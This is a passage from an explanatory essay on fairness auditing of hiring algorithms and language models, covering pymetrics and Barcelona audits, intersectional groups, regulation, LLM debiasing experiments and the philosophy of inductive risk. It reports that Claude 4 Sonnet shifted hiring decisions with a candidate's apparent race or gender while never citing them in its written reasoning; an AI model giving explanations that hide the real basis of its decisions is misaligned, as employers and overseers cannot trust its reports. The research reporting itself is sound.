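When the researchers pooled all the applications, pymetrics passed. Its models recommended 58.3 per cent of white applicants and 52.5 per cent of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, and the ratios for the other racial groups were also above 0.8. pymetrics' own researchers had reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

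But US guidelines apply the four-fifths rule to each job, so Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant (too large to attribute easily to chance). Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 82 (10.6 per cent) showed adverse impact on them, and these 82 received 25.87 per cent of Black applicants' applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications would have gone through. For Asian applicants, 5.3 per cent of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74 per cent of Asian applicants' applications.

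A small example shows how pooling can hide this. Suppose a vendor screens for ten jobs, and each attracts 100 white and 100 Black applicants. Nine of the models treat the groups equally and one does not:

| | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs | 450 of 900 | 450 of 900 | 1.00 |
| Tenth job | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.50 |
| All ten jobs | 500 of 1,000 | 475 of 1,000 | 0.95 |

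The vendor's overall ratio is well above 0.8, but that doesn't help a Black applicant who wants the tenth job. In the pymetrics data, even averages for broad types of occupation hid the problem, except in architecture and engineering.

Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. If applicants were treated equally in all 772 positions, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding a difference, about 39 positions would fail by chance. The researchers used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence from each test so that, on average, no more than 5 per cent of the reported findings are false. This reduced the number of positions flagged for adverse impact from 136 to 82 for Black applicants, from 46 to 6 for Hispanic applicants, and from 17 to 4 for white applicants. The evidence of adverse impact on Hispanic and white applicants is therefore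 much weaker.

About 60 per cent of applicants had no race recorded, and employers could decide whether pymetrics was allowed to ask. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted the people affected, because some applicants with no race recorded will have applied for the same positions, and the study excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants gave their race. They seem right about the number of people, but the percentages could be too high or too low if applicants who did not give their race fared differently from those who did.

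The results also do not prove that any employer broke the law. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, goes further than the study by describing them as what federal guidelines "define as discriminatory outcomes". Adverse impact can be enough to start an investigation, but an employer may be able to show that the test serves a business need and that no less discriminatory test would do so equally well. Bommasani and colleagues had no data on how well applicants would have done the job, and the 2020 auditors did not examine this either, so neither study shows whether the games select good employees.

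Both studies can be right. A model may treat racial groups similarly among past players in general but not among the people who apply for one particular job. The studies also used different cut-offs, and pymetrics may have built some of the models in the later study before the auditors saw its code. pymetrics told the auditors that it retested deployed models on real applicants and replaced any that failed. The audit did not cover this retesting, which was the safeguard most likely to catch the problem.

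An audit of group averages also does not measure what happens to one person across several employers. pymetrics stores an applicant's game results and reuses them for 330 days. Among people who applied for four positions, 10 per cent were rejected for all four. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8 per cent, the figure would have been about 3 per cent. Any consistent test will repeatedly reject people who do badly on it, so the excess is not necessarily unfair. But if the games mismeasure someone, every employer that uses them may repeat the mistake.

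### The whole hiring process in Barcelona

A screening model is only one step in hiring. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the full process at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency. Its analysts turn an employer's requirements into search terms, search for candidates on a commercial platform called TalentClue, and choose a shortlist for the employer. The data covered about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022.

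Overall, women and men seemed to do about equally well. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, which implies an impact ratio of about 0.93. The difference was not statistically significant. Galdón-Clavell argues that auditors checking the model's output would have looked only at these totals and called the system fair. Nobody audited the model itself, and TalentClue's vendor did not reveal how its matching works, so the comparison is hypothetical.

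The picture changed when Galdón-Clavell looked at who reached the shortlist for different kinds of job:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

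Women did as well as men in low-paid and part-time work, but worse in better-paid and full-time work. The data also contained no candidates aged 55 or over, although people of that age make up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the dataset.

These figures do not show who or what caused the gaps. The agency's data did not include candidates' qualifications, so the shortlisted men may or may not have been better qualified. TalentClue also lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, and the agency kept no record of when they did so. An audit of the matching software alone could not have shown whether analysts were using those filters to exclude women.

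The result would also have depended on the year. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022, while the overall rate halved. Galdón-Clavell therefore recommends continuous monitoring as well as periodic audits. Eticas, the organisation behind the study, carries out audits, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but Amsterdam's experience also supports it.

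### Groups within groups

A tool can treat women and men equally, and migrants and citizens equally, while treating migrant women badly. Suppose 400 people apply for an interview:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Migrants | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
| Total | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

An audit can find an impact ratio of 1 between men and women, and between migrants and citizens, even when migrant women are selected a quarter as often as migrant men. Michael Kearns and colleagues called this "fairness gerrymandering" in 2018, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to produce a desired result. A developer who adjusts a model until the overall selection rates match may unintentionally shift the disparity to combined groups such as migrant women.

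The 2020 audit of pymetrics excluded combined groups because US regulators did not treat them as protected. According to Wilson and colleagues, pymetrics was interested in testing them, but choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard outside the regulations might have given someone grounds to sue.

Bommasani and colleagues tested groups defined by both race and gender. They found that 43.8 per cent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women, and 35.4 per cent of Black men's went to positions with adverse impact on Black men. The figure for Black applicants as a whole was 25.9 per cent. Part of the difference may come from the method, which compares each group with the most successful one. Dividing people into more groups tends to raise the highest success rate, which makes every other group look worse.

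Testing every combination of characteristics soon leaves groups too small to give reliable results. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce 1,024 combinations, so 10,000 applicants spread evenly would leave about ten people in each. Even if every applicant had the same 50 per cent chance of selection, we should expect about 176 of those groups to have three or fewer people selected.

Requiring statistical significance removes many of these false alarms, but it can also let tools with real disparities pass when groups are small. Suppose a tool selects 15 of 30 applicants from one group and 8 of 30 from another. The impact ratio is 0.53, but the difference is not significant by the test Bommasani and colleagues used. An auditor needs roughly 390 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap between selection rates of 50 and 40 per cent.

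Barcelona's results for small groups show how uncertain such figures can be. The shortlist rate was 3.5 per cent for non-binary candidates and 11.9 per cent for men, but the data contained 285 non-binary entries, so 3.5 per cent is about ten entries. The study also reports that analysts forwarded 0.077 per cent of candidates from outside the EU to employers, and that the group numbered 242. These numbers cannot both be right, because even one person out of 242 would be 0.4 per cent.

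### Why a longer checklist is not enough

An auditor could not certify that two groups are alike by running a finite list of tests, even with unlimited data. *The Pokémon Theorem* proves that if the groups' data differ at all, they can pass every test on the list and still fail another.

The proof is geometric. Two aircraft can have the same latitude and longitude but be at different heights. Measuring height too would settle whether their positions match, because space has three dimensions, but data about people can differ in far more ways. Suppose half of group A scores 40 on a test and half scores 60, while everyone in group B scores 50. The groups have the same average but different spreads. Comparing the spreads would reveal this difference, but other groups could match on both average and spread and still differ in some other way.

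To make this precise, the proof represents each group's data as a point in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Let δ be the arrow from group B's point to group A's. Each fairness criterion compares the average of some quantity c in the two groups, which amounts to measuring δ along one direction, v:

average of c in group A − average of c in group B = v · δ

The criterion is satisfied when v is at right angles to δ, because the result is then zero. If every criterion on the checklist is satisfied, δ is at right angles to every v. But the groups differ, so δ is not zero, and a new criterion that measures along δ will detect the difference. Unlike the classical impossibility theorems, this argument does not require unequal base rates.

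Longer checklists can still be useful. The largest difference an audit could miss shrinks as the auditor adds well-chosen criteria. On the COMPAS data, it was too small to measure after two criteria, although these were mathematical directions chosen to capture as much of the variation in the data as possible, not the metrics auditors normally use. An auditor who cares about only a limited set of comparisons can also cover all of them. For example, checking the averages of ten inputs also covers every weighted sum of those averages.

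### Removing the group from the data

If the problem is that the groups' data differ, a developer could try to remove the difference before training a model. Fair representation learning converts people's records into new features that are meant to carry no information about group membership. Any model built on those features should be fair.

*The Pokémon Theorem* shows that this cannot fully work when base rates differ. For every such model to satisfy both demographic parity and equal error rates, the features must be distributed identically in the two groups, both overall and among people with the same outcome. Features that meet both conditions cannot help predict the outcome. If people with and without the outcome had different features, the group with more people who have the outcome would have a different mix of features overall. Demographic parity conflicts with equal error rates for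 a single tool for the same reason.

Partial removal is possible, and the paper calculates how much prediction a given amount of fairness costs:

predictive signal ≤ (ε + ρ) / gap in base rates

For a tool that flags people, the predictive signal is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. ε is the gap between the groups' selection rates, and ρ is the gap in their true positive rates or in their false positive rates, whichever is larger.

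The repaired two-group tool is exactly on this limit, with ρ at 0, ε at 0.18 and a signal of 0.18 / 0.3 = 0.6. An operator could halve the selection gap by clearing a random half of people without using the tool. The tool would then flag 25 and 16 per cent of the two groups, but its true and false positive rates would fall to 40 and 10 per cent, which would also halve its signal.

This straight-line trade-off, or frontier, continues up to the strongest signal possible with equal error rates. To get a stronger signal, the operator must let the error rates differ. In tests on three datasets, most existing methods for learning fair features fell well below the frontier, so they lost more predictive power than they had to. Randomised thresholds, set separately for each group, came close to the frontier, but they face the usual objections to separate cut-offs.

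### Is every difference unfair?

*The Pokémon Theorem* treats any remaining difference between the groups' data as unfairness, which is a much stronger assumption than anything in the geometry. Suppose older applicants have more years of work experience than younger ones. A criterion that compares average experience will fail however the employer hires, even by lottery. In its basic form, the theorem compares the people rather than the decisions about them, so the criterion that fails may have nothing to do with how the tool treats anyone.

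Applying the theorem to scores instead of people's data avoids the lottery problem, because a lottery gives both groups the same distribution of scores. But a difference in scores between groups is not necessarily unfair. In Hedden's coin example, people in the two rooms had different scores and error rates, although nobody was treated unfairly because of their room.

The theorem establishes that passing five tests does not guarantee passing a sixth. Whether the sixth matters requires a separate argument. The gap between full-time and part-time jobs in Barcelona matters because full-time work usually pays more. A gap in how quickly men and women played one of pymetrics' games would matter only if it affected who got recommended or showed that the game was measuring the wrong thing. The paper's advice to choose criteria deliberately for the people a system affects is sensible, and following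 it does not require calling every difference unfair.

### What the rules require

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was an early test of compulsory audits. According to Fisher Phillips' *Happy Early New Year* (2022), employers must conduct a bias audit before using an automated hiring tool, post a summary of the results, and give certain notices to city residents. Employers can meet these requirements even if the audit result is poor.

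Few employers seem to have complied. Galdón-Clavell cites a 2024 study of 391 employers, in which 5 per cent had posted an audit, and 96 per cent of the posted audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. We can learn little about hiring tools in general from that high pass rate, because employers have discretion over whether the law covers them, and one with a bad result has a reason to decide that it does not. Bommasani and colleagues add that the city appears to tell auditors in its guidance to merge a vendor's data from several employers, the kind of pooling that hid the disparities at pymetrics.

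Enforcement has been weak too. The New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the city had found one. The city agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

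The European Union's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk. Their developers were due to comply by August 2026, but amendments agreed in May moved the deadline to 2 December 2027. A draft technical standard, prEN 18283, will help determine how developers test for bias, and it opened for public comment in October 2026. *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What "Fair" Means* (Napolitano, 2026) reports that the draft requires developers to identify the groups at risk, choose and justify a metric for each risk, and set the acceptable margin of error before testing. According to the draft, developers cannot optimise every metric at once.

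Fixing the metric and the margin in advance would stop a company from picking whichever test it passed. But the draft requires tests only of a system's data and output. It recommends testing real-world outcomes, where an auditor would look for the kind of disparity found in Barcelona. Developers would share their choices with the authorities, not with applicants, and Napolitano notes that most developers of high-risk systems in areas such as employment will assess their own compliance.

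US federal policy has moved away from such tests. Under the legal theory of disparate impact, a neutral-looking practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if nobody intended them. The four-fifths rule screens for such effects. President Trump's Executive Order 14281 targeted the theory in 2025. The FTC gave up disparate-impact cases in August 2026, arguing that they exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The second argument has some merit, since pymetrics did reject models because of their results by race. But it did so before the models had scored any applicants, and the models themselves did not use race.

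The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, is also moving to withdraw guidance on hiring. *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (Colvin, 2026) reports that in October the agency voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on screening applicants with criminal records. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding unintentional discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. That description fits the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would remove the official basis for the test that pymetrics passed, though Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the law under which workers bring discrimination claims, would remain in force.

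In December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to stop requiring companies to report the race and sex of their workers, ending a rule from 1966 (Hsu, 2026, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race*). Bommasani and colleagues had recommended that agencies collect more information, including applicants' results across different employers. The old reports covered staff, not applicants, so they could not have revealed the disparities at pymetrics, but the commission had used them for six decades to look for signs of discrimination.

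## Can a large language model be debiased?

pymetrics built a separate model for each job, so its auditors knew which decision each model would inform. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no such fixed purpose. A company trains one on a huge amount of text, and customers then use the same model to screen job applicants, draft emails or answer medical questions. Most fairness metrics compare how groups fare in one decision, so it is unclear what it would mean for the whole model to pass them.

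### The case that general fairness is impossible

*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) argues that no general-purpose language model can satisfy even one demanding fairness metric across all its uses.

One reason is that free text reveals which groups people belong to. A lender can delete the column for sex from a spreadsheet, but a developer can't delete every clue to a person's sex from the books and websites a model learns from. Trying to do so can also remove useful information. Anthis and colleagues give the example of a woman who had an easy trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If "Portugal" is deleted, a reader can no longer tell that she probably went to Brazil.

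Fairness also depends on the population. Suppose a model recommends every applicant with a nursing certificate for a care job. In a town where 30 per cent of both the men and the women who apply have one, the model satisfies demographic parity. In a town where 40 per cent of the women and 20 per cent of the men have one, the same model fails. Its developer would have to make it fair for every town, job and protected group at once, and a correction for one use can cause harm in another. For example, teaching a model to ignore pregnancy could make it fairer for lending but less safe for medical care.

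A third problem is that a system combining several models can be unfair even if each model is fair on its own. Suppose one model reads applicants' CVs and another assesses their interviews, and each approves 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 50 of the 100 in group B. Applicants need approval from both models. If the models approve the same 50 people in group A, but only 20 people in group B are approved by both, then 50 people from group A get through and 20 from group B.

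Testing a model for bias in one use may also reveal little about its bias in another. Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) report that recent models do so well on common bias tests that the tests no longer distinguish between them. Yet in more than 650,000 open-ended stories by 23 models, the researchers found over 1,500 associations between social characteristics that appeared more often than expected. Not all were harmful, but the common tests would not have shown them.

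These are good arguments against certifying a model as fair for every purpose, but they are much weaker when an employer uses the model only to choose whom to interview for one job. The applicants are then known and each decision is yes or no, so an auditor can calculate an impact ratio in the usual way. If the employer combines several models, the auditor can test the final shortlist. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend tests for specific contexts, and they acknowledge that their argument is not a mathematical proof.

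The problem with free text remains even in a narrow task, though its effect on decisions may be small. *Beyond the Name* (2026) found that models could often infer ethnicity from résumés after the researchers removed the identifying fields. But when the models scored candidates out of 100, any effect of ethnicity that the models shared was below 0.13 points.

### Telling a model not to discriminate

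The simplest way to debias a language model is to add an anti-bias instruction to the prompt, the text a user gives it. Earlier studies had found that this removed nearly all racial and gender bias from hiring decisions. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested whether it still worked when the prompt was more like one an employer would write. They used 111 information technology résumés and varied the names to suggest that the candidate was Black or white and male or female. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions.

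With a bare prompt, the gaps in interview rates were about 2 percentage points or less. The researchers then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap between Black and white candidates rose from 2 to 11 points for Mistral Small, an open model, and reached 6 to 9 points for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gap in the main results was 12 points. Whenever gaps appeared, they favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

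Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's statements about diversity were responsible, but removing the statements made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering eliminated the gap. The gap returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates.

An employer also could not have spotted the problem by reading the models' explanations. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the researchers changed the candidate's apparent race or gender, but it never mentioned either in its written reasoning.

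Prompts can also have side effects. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested models from 2023 and 2024 with an instruction to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, a request to give reasons, or both. Neither prompt reliably reduced the gaps between women and men, but asking for reasons made the models up to 40 per cent less likely to hire anyone.

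### Editing the model's internal numbers

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks changed these numbers directly. They compared the average activations for texts about white and Black people, and the difference gave them a direction associated with race. They found one for gender in the same way. Whenever the model processed a résumé, they moved each activation to a neutral point along each direction:

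new activation = v − (v · u − b) × u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction, and v · u measures how far v lies along that direction. The neutral point b is halfway between the two groups' averages. If texts about white people average 3 along the race direction and texts about Black people average 1, then b is 2. An activation at 3.4 moves down by 1.4, and one at 0.8 moves up by 1.2. Both end at 2, so later steps in the model can't distinguish them along that direction.

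This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. The researchers derived the directions from a separate set of invented scenarios, so they had not simply fitted the correction to their test résumés. The correction also worked when the résumés gave no names but mentioned an alumni network. The models had favoured people linked to Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black colleges, over people linked to Georgetown and Emory. A correction based on race would not have narrowed that gap much if other differences between the colleges had caused it.

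After the edit, scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for two versions of Gemma 3. A cruder edit, which set the position along each direction to zero, left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

The study covered only two races, Black and white, and two genders, male and female, and most of its prompts lacked detailed job descriptions. The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers, so the researchers could edit the four open models but not GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini, whose developers do not release those numbers.

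### Why other tests find less bias

A year later, Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Minimal But Conditional*, reported very small effects of race and gender in three then-current models. The study included 30,384 evaluations, according to Zhao and Wei (2026) in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*. Pavlopoulos first confirmed that the models responded to real differences in candidates' quality, then tried to provoke bias with weaker candidates, looser prompts and mentions of cultural fit. The effects stayed small, although the one open model reacted to a few explicit signs of minority status.

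The choice of models may explain part of the difference. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of candidates who were identical except for a typically Black or white name. These are some of the results, with a positive gap favouring white candidates:

| Model | Released | Gap in callback rates (percentage points) |
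|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | +2.12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | −0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | −3.01 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | November 2024 | −0.16 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | −0.14 (not significant) |

Nine of the 13 later models significantly favoured Black candidates, and none significantly favoured white candidates. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' alignment efforts first overcorrected the bias and later moved closer to neutrality. That is plausible, and the direction matches what Karvonen and Marks found. But only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, and GLM-5.1, one of the newer ones, still had a gap of 1.6 points. The prompt was also short, with no description of company culture or instruction to be highly selective, so GPT-5.4-mini's good result doesn't show how it would behave in the settings that caused problems in 2025. None of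 these results cover the stronger models that companies have released since April.

Measured bias also depends on whether a model assesses candidates separately or compares them. Rozado (2026) found that models favoured female names when they chose between two candidates, but were closer to parity when they assessed résumés one at a time. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) found that many models instead showed larger differences in scores than in direct comparisons. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) reports that Vohra and Ravikiran tested applications for jobs, loans and medical care that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a reliable effect of the name, and switching from rating to ranking changed the results about as much as the names did.

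A model can also favour different groups at different stages of hiring. In tests by Gerszberg and colleagues, models were 14 per cent more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but most recommended paying women less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five mostly older models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. The male versions received estimates 1 to 3 per cent higher on average. Part of that gap came from wording, because the researchers had also described the women with words such as "understanding" and the men with words such as "technical". With identical wording, male names, titles and pronouns still raised the estimates in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert.

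Finally, some tests could hardly have detected bias. In *Beyond the Name*, most models shortlisted every candidate, so their selection rates could not differ between groups. Small differences in scores can also have large effects if many applicants score almost the same. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 applicants miss the cut-off by 0.13 points or less. Raising everyone's score by 0.13 would get all 100 an interview and increase the interview rate by 10 percentage points.

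### Ignoring names does not equalise results

Experiments that swap names show whether a model treats the same résumé differently under another name, but not how it treats the people who actually apply. Suppose a model ignores names and interviews 60 per cent of applicants with a degree from a prestigious university and 20 per cent of the rest. If half of group A and a quarter of group B have such a degree, the model interviews 40 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. The impact ratio is 0.75, although swapping names would reveal no bias.

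*Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* found that newer models had become less biased by race and gender but still had significant biases about educational background. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. The lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.809 or less for the best general-purpose language models, and 0.957 for Match Score, a specialised hiring model that was also more accurate. The vendor of Match Score ran the comparison, so an independent replication would be valuable.

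### When groups should be treated differently

Telling a model to ignore group membership may suit a hiring decision, but it can produce wrong answers elsewhere. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 sets of fairness tests for language models and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating every group the same. They wrote 16,000 new questions, half of which require the model to distinguish between groups.

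One question concerns whether a clothing store that bans employees from wearing head coverings could refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab, or either. US employers must reasonably accommodate religious practice, so the correct answer is the baseball cap, and a model that treats the two alike gets the law wrong.

Wang and colleagues use two measures. Difference awareness is the share of questions requiring a distinction that the model answers correctly. Contextual awareness checks that it does not make distinctions everywhere:

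contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + distinctions where none was warranted)

Suppose a model correctly distinguishes between groups in 600 out of 1,000 questions that require it, and wrongly distinguishes between them in 200 out of 1,000 questions that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 / 1,000, or 0.6, and its contextual awareness is 600 / 800, or 0.75. A model that always treated groups alike would have a difference awareness of zero.

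GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on two widely used sets of bias tests, but rarely above 0.75 on the new measures. Adding anti-bias prompts to three of the larger models lowered difference awareness in nearly every case. For instance, a model's answer about which sex was overrepresented in an occupation would change from women, which was correct, to neither. Prompts that encouraged distinctions also led the models to make them where they should not.

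Some of the questions have no factual answer. In one set, the model must say whether employers should make more effort to recruit underrepresented groups, and "yes" counts as correct in certain cases. People who oppose affirmative action could reasonably reject that scoring, and Wang and colleagues advise users to choose the tests whose values they share. The headwear question is harder to dismiss. The ten models tested all date from 2024 or earlier, but the more capable ones were no better at recognising differences, so newer models may still have the problem.

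These results also suggest caution about internal editing. Karvonen and Marks checked general knowledge but not questions like the one about the hijab. An employer could avoid the risk by using the edit only for screening, but this again works only if the task is narrow.

### Correcting a closed model from outside

Organisations that rent a closed model can still adjust its answers. In *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box*, Xian, Wan and Zhao (2025) ask the language model for probabilities and feed them into a small second model, which makes the final decision. For example, to equalise error rates across racial groups when predicting who earns over $50,000, they ask how likely a person is to earn that much, and how likely the person is to belong to each group in either case. They then correct these probabilities using real examples and train the second model to be accurate while meeting the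 chosen fairness metric.

This worked well on five datasets with four language models, although only one, GPT-4o, was closed. It did particularly well against the alternatives when there was little training data.

The method works only if the provider reveals the probabilities behind the model's answers or the organisation can estimate them, for instance by asking the same question many times. The organisation also needs past cases in which it knows both the correct answer and each person's group. An employer that has never recorded who did well in a job cannot equalise error rates this way, and one with biased records will build the bias into the correction.

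Once trained, the system doesn't need data on anyone's group, because it uses the language model's estimate. Suppose a lender approves people whose predicted chance of repaying is at least 50 per cent, and the correction adds 5 percentage points multiplied by the estimated probability that the applicant belongs to group B. Two applicants each start at 48 per cent. The first has a 90 per cent estimated probability of being in group B, so their score rises to 52.5 per cent and they get the loan. The second has a 10 per cent probability, so their score rises only to 48.5 per cent and they are refused. This resembles using a separate cut-off for each group and is open to the same objections, and the estimate of a person's group may also be wrong.

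The method also requires a fixed list of possible answers. A lender can adjust the probability of a yes or a no, but someone who asks the model for a reference letter has no equivalent number to adjust.

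## Can any analysis be neutral?

The lender that corrected its language model's predictions approved people whose chance of repaying was at least 50 per cent. It could learn from its records who had repaid past loans, but not whether the cut-off should be 50 per cent, 30 or 80. Philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether choices like this bring value judgements into the analysis itself, or analysts can leave those judgements to somebody else.

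### The argument from inductive risk

Under the ideal of value-free science, moral and political values play no part in judging whether a hypothesis is true. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, Douglas connects this ideal with the 1930s and 1940s, when philosophers wanted to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the time.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that nobody can meet it. He thought the usual arguments against the ideal were weak. Choosing which problem to study involves values, but that choice comes before the scientific work. Scientists have prejudices, but they can try to keep them out of their results. Rudner's own argument applies even to a scientist with no prejudices. Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, sets it out in four steps:

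1. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their job.
2. To accept one, they must decide that it is probable enough.
3. That decision presupposes value judgements.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their job.

Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one risks being wrong. Philosophers call this inductive risk. How much evidence to demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would want much stronger evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Even the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance involves this judgement, because it allows a false positive in about one in twenty tests where there is no real effect.

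### The costs behind a threshold

The same judgement is behind the formula that Corbett-Davies and Goel use to set a threshold. Suppose a person has a risk r of the outcome, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. Flagging the person is a mistake with probability 1 − r, and not flagging them is a mistake with probability r. Flagging has the lower expected cost when:

r × M > (1 − r) × F

which rearranges to:

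r > F / (F + M)

Equal costs give a threshold of 0.5, and a miss four times as bad as a false alarm gives 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Take 100 people who each have a 30 per cent risk:

| | Flag all 100 | Flag nobody |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 70 | 0 |
| Misses | 0 | 30 |
| Total cost if both mistakes cost 1 | 70 | 30 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 4 | 70 | 120 |

Two analysts could agree on every figure in the data and still recommend opposite policies. Records can help estimate some of the costs, such as the money an agency loses on an average overpayment, but they can't determine how much money is worth losing to spare an honest family an inspection.

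Outsiders can also use the formula in reverse, to calculate how an organisation would have to weigh the two kinds of error to justify the threshold it already uses. If Smart Check's scores had been accurate probabilities, Amsterdam's threshold of 0.56 would have suited a city that thought a needless investigation about 1.3 times as bad as a missed case. But the true probability at that score may have been as low as 9 per cent. Flagging people at 9 per cent makes sense only if a missed case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, which is hard to reconcile with the city's aim of investigating fewer people.

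At France's CNAF, which has no fixed threshold, whoever decides how many inspectors to employ is making the same judgement about costs.

### Leaving the decision to others

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, granted that anyone who accepts hypotheses has to make value judgements. He concluded that scientists should not accept hypotheses, but should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

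His main example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor might use it on children and a vet on pet monkeys. Suppose the evidence makes it 99 per cent probable that the batch is safe. If the vet thinks using a bad batch would be 50 times as bad as discarding a good one, the probability of safety needed to justify using it is 50/51, or about 98 per cent, and the vet should go ahead. If the doctor thinks it would be 1,000 times as bad, the probability needed is about 99.9 per cent, and the doctor should not. A scientist who simply declared the batch safe or unsafe would mislead one of them, whereas reporting the 99 per cent probability would help both decide.

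Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 99 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 99 per cent, and could be wrong about that too. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses is not a scientist's job, even when they are about probabilities. But he counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties for his own view. He conceded that these difficulties might defeat his view, though he did not think they would save Rudner's.

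The philosopher Gregor Betz offered another defence of value-free science in 2013. He argued that analysts who are unsure of a figure can hedge it, for instance by giving a range or stating its assumptions, until the claim is beyond reasonable doubt. They then no longer need to weigh the consequences of error, just as we don't when we state an everyday fact. Betz also argued on democratic grounds that unelected experts should not settle policy through their own values.

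Hedging is good practice, and sometimes it is enough. If a household's risk is between 20 and 40 per cent and the threshold is 50, the inspector knows what to do. If the threshold is 30, the risk could be on either side of it. Someone also has to decide how wide the range should be. For an analyst who builds a model from limited data, Rudner's answer seems right, because wrongly deciding that the model is good enough to report could harm people. Jeffrey's division of labour doesn't make the probability free of values, but it is still useful because it stops the analyst from also choosing the threshold for everyone else.

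### Applying the argument to algorithms

Johnson argues in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?* that even an ideal engineer, immune to commercial pressure, could not build an algorithm without relying on values. One reason is inductive risk. Software that detects people and switches on office lights can be wrong 30 per cent of the time and merely annoy them, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a self-driving car. An engineer told only to make the software "accurate" would not know when to stop improving it.

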